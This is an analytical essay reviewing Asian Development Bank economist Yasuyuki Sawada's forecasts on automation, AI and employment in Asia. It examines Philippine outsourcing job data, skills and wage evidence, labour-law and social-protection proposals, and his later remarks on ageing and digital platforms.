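The World Bank's economists found no discernible effect of AI on employment in the region by 2025. A year later, the ILO found that occupations exposed to AI were still growing in Southeast Asia. This is consistent with the World Bank's finding, but the ILO measured exposure and did not estimate AI's effect. So there is no sign yet that AI has broken the pattern, but also no evidence that it will create more jobs than it replaces.

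The offset may be weaker with AI than with robots. Only about 10% of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific involve tasks that AI complements, against 30% in advanced economies, so a smaller share of workers could become more productive and better paid by using it. Some of the income gains could also go abroad. When a Manila office replaces clerks with a service bought from an American company, part of the saving becomes income in the United States, and little of that will be spent in Manila.

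The emergence of new occupations is now the more doubtful of his two reasons. Most of the new job titles the bank counted were in software and data, and the ILO now places software developers in the group second most exposed to AI. Sawada was right that such jobs would appear, and prompt engineers and cloud engineers are recent examples. But the reinstatement effect depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks for long enough to build careers in them, and in computing that is much less certain than it was in 2018. Jobs in nursing and teaching are safer, provided that Asian households and governments become rich enough to pay for them.

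## Who he thought would lose, what he asked of governments, and whether his emphasis changed

In 2018 Sawada told Garton that people with "weaker foundation skills face hurdles in seizing the opportunities", and that low-skilled workers would probably see slower wage growth, which would make inequality worse. Foundation skills are the ones people learn best as children. The bank's economists included digital literacy and teamwork as well as reading, writing and arithmetic. On this view, a low-skilled worker could keep her job despite automation and still lose, because her pay would grow more slowly than other workers'.

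### The evidence on skills and pay

The bank's economists studied about a decade of employment in five countries. *What does automation mean for Asia's job prospects?* (Ravelo, 2018) lists them as India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Jobs heavy in non-routine cognitive tasks, social interaction or computer use grew 2.6 percentage points a year faster than total employment. A later book chapter wrongly gives this as 2.6 times faster. If total employment grew by 1% a year, for example, these jobs would grow by 3.6%. Over ten years, this gap would raise their share of employment from, say, 20% to about 26%.

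Real wages in these jobs also rose faster than in routine and manual work. If skilled jobs had increased only because universities were producing more graduates, competition among those graduates would have held down their pay. Since jobs and pay both grew faster, employers' demand for skills probably grew more than the supply. It is less clear that technology was the reason, because countries also need more managers and teachers as they get richer. On a slide from his September 2018 talk, published by PIDS, Sawada described the result as leaving "low-skill workers behind".

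The Philippines didn't entirely fit the pattern. Routine office jobs grew quickly there, and ABS-CBN's *How technology will change your job* reports that call centre employment rose from under 100,000 in 2004 to around 1 million in 2013.

"Low-skilled" may also be too simple a description of the losers. A month after the outlook came out, Alexandre Dayant, an economist at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, responded with World Bank data for 1995 to 2012. In developing countries, the share of employment in middle-skilled jobs fell over that period, while the shares in low- and high-skilled jobs rose. This fits the Asian Development Bank's own classification of work, since clerks and machine operators in the middle do much of the routine work. Displaced clerks who can't become analysts may compete for jobs with cooks and cleaners, which lowers cooks' and cleaners' pay even though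 no machine can do their work.

The World Bank's later estimate of robots' effects in Southeast Asia supports Sawada's warning about low-skilled workers more clearly than his optimism about the total number of jobs.

### The op-ed of January 2019

Sawada was still an optimist in his op-ed, although he opened it, oddly, by attributing to other people a view he had spent the previous year defending. "Technology optimists", he wrote, argue that progress creates many more jobs than it destroys, and they think today's fears are as misplaced as those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He then offered cash machines as support for this view, and near the end he wrote that there were "many reasons to be bullish about the power of technology".

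The warning in the middle of the piece was broader than those of 2018. Sawada now wrote that "even well-paid, new jobs are under threat", and he meant that the danger was slow-moving policy, although AI was a difficulty. The Jakarta Post printed his explanation as: "Not from technology itself, though artificial intelligence and high-performance robots are a challenge." The Express Tribune has "but" in place of Sawada's "though", so its sentence seems to exclude technology as the threat and then name two technologies as the threat. In both papers the next sentence begins "Rather, policies are lagging", which only follows from the Jakarta Post's wording.

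That diagnosis is only partly convincing. Better schools and labour laws would help a call centre agent find other work, but they wouldn't stop a client from replacing her with software. Sawada himself expected automation to keep transforming basic outsourcing work.

### What happened to Philippine outsourcing

His main example was outsourcing in the Philippines, which he credited with creating over a million well-paid clerical jobs in less than 15 years. He wrote that employment growth had slowed by 2019 because the industry needed fewer customer service agents and far more analysts, designers and researchers. He cited a forecast from the industry's association, IBPAP, that low-skilled jobs would fall from 47% of the total in 2016 to 27% in 2022 while high-skilled jobs rose from 15% to 46%.

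The 46% figure is a mistake. BusinessWorld's *Automation to increase jobs but more training needed* and ABS-CBN both report the forecast for three skill levels.

| Skill level | 2016 | Forecast for 2022 | 2022 figure in the op-ed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| Medium | 38% | 46% | – |
| High | 15% | 27% | 46% |

The op-ed gives the medium-skilled figure as the high-skilled one, so readers of either newspaper would have thought the high-skilled share was going to triple. IBPAP expected that share to nearly double.

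The fall in the low-skilled share also overstates the expected job losses. Preliminary results in *BY 2022; IT-BPM TO ADD 1M JOBS*, from the contact centre association CCAP, showed the number of low-skilled workers falling only from 473,000 to about 445,000. Their share would shrink mainly because the industry would add up to a million other jobs. The forecast therefore fits Sawada's argument, since it expected few people to be displaced and many to be hired.

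Hiring was slower than that. IBPAP cut its expected job growth from 8% a year to between 3% and 7%, for a total of 1.42–1.57 million workers in 2022, BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* reported. Employment reached 1.57 million, the top of that range, according to the Manila Bulletin (2023). The total doesn't show whether the low-skilled share fell to 27%. Contact centres and related business services employed 1.68 million of the industry's roughly 1.9 million workers in 2025, so clients clearly still wanted the kind of service the Philippines had always sold.

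### Outsourcing under generative AI

Employment in this industry has kept growing so far, although generative AI should have hit it early because much of its work is answering questions and processing text. Employment rose from 1.82 million in 2024 to 1.9 million in 2025, and the Manila Bulletin (2026) reported a forecast of nearly 1.97 million for 2026. But growth has slowed from 8.2% in 2023 to 4.4% in 2025, with 3.6% expected for 2026, according to Ammachchi (2026) in *The Philippine Paradox*.

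In July 2026 IBPAP cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. It cited AI and foreign competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines' IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026). The economist J.C. Punongbayan was less sure that AI was to blame. He calculated in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, and suggested that IBPAP cut it partly because it had been too ambitious.

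Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reported two IBPAP scenarios that illustrate well what Sawada's case depends on. The last row is calculated by division.

| | 2025 | 2028, slow growth | 2028, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
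| Revenue per worker | $21,300 | $23,400 | $23,600 |

Revenue per worker rises by about 10% in both scenarios, so nearly all of the 290,000-job difference between them comes from how much foreign clients buy. The workforce shrinks slightly if sales grow by 7% and expands by 13% if they grow by 25%. Sawada expected demand to grow faster than productivity across Asia, where most demand comes from the region's own consumers. Philippine outsourcing, however, depends on customers abroad, and American politicians are considering measures to keep call centres in the United States.

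The industry's total is also a poor guide to how beginners are doing, and they were closest to the workers Sawada worried about. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which support staff with AI assistance solved 15% more customer problems per hour, with the least experienced gaining most. That is the reverse of the 2018 pattern, in which new technology favoured the skilled. But he also cites a Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was lagging, mainly because firms were hiring fewer of them. AI may therefore make beginners better at their jobs while making those jobs harder to get. The fall in young people's employment in the most exposed Philippine occupations fits this, though AI may not be the cause.

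### Training for jobs that keep changing

Sawada wanted universities to ask employers which computing skills they needed and to build courses around the answers. He also wanted schools to teach digital and social skills from an early age, and vocational colleges to have links with universities so that adults could retrain. The bank's economists proposed linking them by letting students transfer credits between the two. According to the Philippine News Agency, Sawada suggested at a press briefing that governments help poorer families by adding skills training to conditional cash transfers, which pay households that meet requirements such as keeping their children in school.

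Sawada's advice on general skills and retraining has held up better than his advice on specific courses. Matching courses to employers' needs is difficult because employers can't see very far ahead either. IBPAP has had to lower its targets for both 2022 and 2028. A student who started a four-year programming degree in 2019 would have graduated in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, which can write code.

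ADB's *Skills that Pay* (2025) analysed millions of job advertisements in seven countries and found that employers wanted digital skills, and paid more for them, well outside the technology industry. The Philippines has been slow to teach these skills on the scale its outsourcing firms want. Kashiwabara's Japanese policy brief on the industry's growth strategy, *さらなるサービス高度化を狙うフィリピン IT-BPM 産業の成長戦略* (柏原, 2026), dates the start of joint training by firms, government and universities to 2024–2025, at least five years after the op-ed. Difficulty finding and training workers still held the industry back.

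Punongbayan asked the government, "upskill into what?" He wanted it to judge training by whether trainees found jobs, kept them and earned more. He also wanted firms to offer paid apprenticeships, because automation may remove the simple tasks on which recruits used to learn. Sawada proposed nothing similar and assumed that people with the right skills would find a way into work.

### Protecting workers instead of jobs

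Sawada's most contentious proposal was that labour law should "protect workers rather than jobs". Laws protect jobs by making dismissal slow or expensive, whereas protecting workers means giving them an income and health cover whether or not they keep their jobs. He asked countries such as India and Indonesia to reconsider their strict rules on layoffs and fixed-term contracts, and to introduce modern social protection.

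The protection would include minimum wages for a large part of the workforce, limits on working hours, unemployment insurance, and workfare, which gives unemployed people paid public work. Health care, pensions and other benefits would belong to the worker, who would keep them when she changed jobs. For example, a driver who works for three delivery companies could have one pension account that all three pay into, and keep it if she left. Sawada thought digital identity systems such as India's Aadhaar would make this easier to run.

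There is a reasonable argument for looser dismissal rules, because employers who can't easily dismiss people will be careful about hiring them, and new technology creates jobs in different firms from those where it destroys them. But a government can relax these rules with one law, at little cost to its budget, while unemployment insurance needs contributions, staff who can check claims, and years of preparation. Workers could easily lose job security long before they get insurance, if they ever get it.

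Sawada proposed looser labor rules and social protection in the same sentence, and the Asian Development Bank wrote that flexibility "needs to be accompanied by programs that support the unemployed". But he didn't say which should come first, and he wanted unemployment insurance "tailored to reflect the fiscal health of the government". A poor government could therefore offer very little insurance and still loosen its rules in full. It would be safer to change the dismissal rules only once the insurance was paying claims.

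This can go wrong even without a new law. Ammachchi writes that employers in the Philippines can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, suspending their work without formally dismissing them. Workers accuse TTEC, an American outsourcing company, of doing this to at least 1,500 call centre staff. The law has preserved these people's jobs on paper without protecting them, as Sawada feared. But the employer has also gained flexibility without an adequate safety net for workers, which his critics would fear.

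This bargain does not cover most workers in the region. Dayant put the informal sector at 60%, and people without formal contracts have no dismissal protection to give up and usually no employer to pay insurance contributions for them. The bank's economists proposed public works and income transfers for this group, which governments would have to fund from taxes.

### The Lowy Institute's criticism

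The bank's economists proposed more progressive income taxes and higher revenue from taxes on capital gains, inheritance and property. The money would pay for education, unemployment benefits, health insurance and transfers to the poor. Dayant's main complaint, that the outlook "does not address how Asian leaders can solve inequalities" caused by technology, is therefore wrong as stated. He discussed some of these proposals himself later in the same article.

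He had better reason to doubt that governments would carry them out. Many Asian countries collect little tax, struggle with evasion and enforce their labour laws poorly, and taxes on property and inheritance fall on people with political influence. The outlook's highlights mention the low revenue but don't include an estimate of what the new taxes would raise. In his Jakarta Post op-ed, Sawada described what the safety net should contain but didn't mention taxes or say who should pay for it, although he had called for "income redistribution" in his signed statement nine months earlier.

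In 2025 the World Bank made similar recommendations on skills, mobility and social insurance. It also asked governments to reconsider tax policies that encourage too much automation, a recommendation that is not in the ADB's highlights. For example, if a country taxes wages heavily but lets firms deduct the cost of machines, an employer may automate work that people could do more cheaply. Changing such policies would reduce the number of people who lose out from automation, whereas the ADB's economists wanted to use taxes to compensate them.

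### Ageing, platforms and the pandemic

After January 2019 Sawada spoke about technology mostly when discussing other subjects. In November 2019 the bank published a report on ageing, and Gillian Cortez of BusinessWorld quoted him as saying that the right technology policies "could extend working lives". He called the economic gain from healthier, better-educated older workers a "silver dividend". According to the East-West Center's summary, the report covered both machines that replace labour and tools that help people keep working. It also recommended lifelong learning and more flexible labour laws, much as he had in the op-ed.

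When ageing shrinks a workforce, a robot may replace someone who has retired, without anyone losing a job. This applies much more to South Korea or China than to the Philippines or Pakistan, where large numbers of young people still need work. Older workers do not necessarily benefit, since the World Bank later found that robots had pushed some of them into informal jobs.

By December 2021, Sawada had added a fifth reason for optimism, that ageing induces countries to adopt technology. It appears in his slides for the finance ministry, but the presentation's title refers to the 2018 outlook, so he may have added the point well before 2021. The bank's page for ADB's *Asian Development Outlook* (2018) shows that it had linked the two subjects by May 2018, when the outlook was presented at an event on ageing workforces.

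During the pandemic he turned to digital platforms. In February 2021 The Vibes reported his department's estimate that digital growth would create about 65 million jobs a year in Asia and the Pacific until 2025. The Philippine Institute for Development Studies reported a figure of 2.2 million a year for the Philippines, more than the country's outsourcing industry employs today. These numbers come from a simulation in which the digital sector grows by 20%, so they add nothing to the evidence that technology creates jobs. He paired them with a familiar warning about disruption. The Daily Star's *Digital platforms providing new growth opportunities* quotes him calling for rules to "manage the disruptions and maximize the gains".

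Sawada's argument changed little over time, and the only real addition was ageing. He warned about workers being left behind in his first statement on the subject and asked for retraining and employment insurance within weeks, so his worries in 2019 were not new. The op-ed is gloomier than his speeches mainly because its subject was policy, and in 2021 he was as hopeful as he had ever been. His topics followed the bank's reports, as one would expect of its chief spokesperson.

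Sawada was still speaking about ageing after he left the bank. His May 2022 slides, *Population Aging in Asia*, list technology among the ways to help older people stay in work, along with better health and education. ChatGPT came out six months later, so none of these statements shows what he thinks about generative AI.
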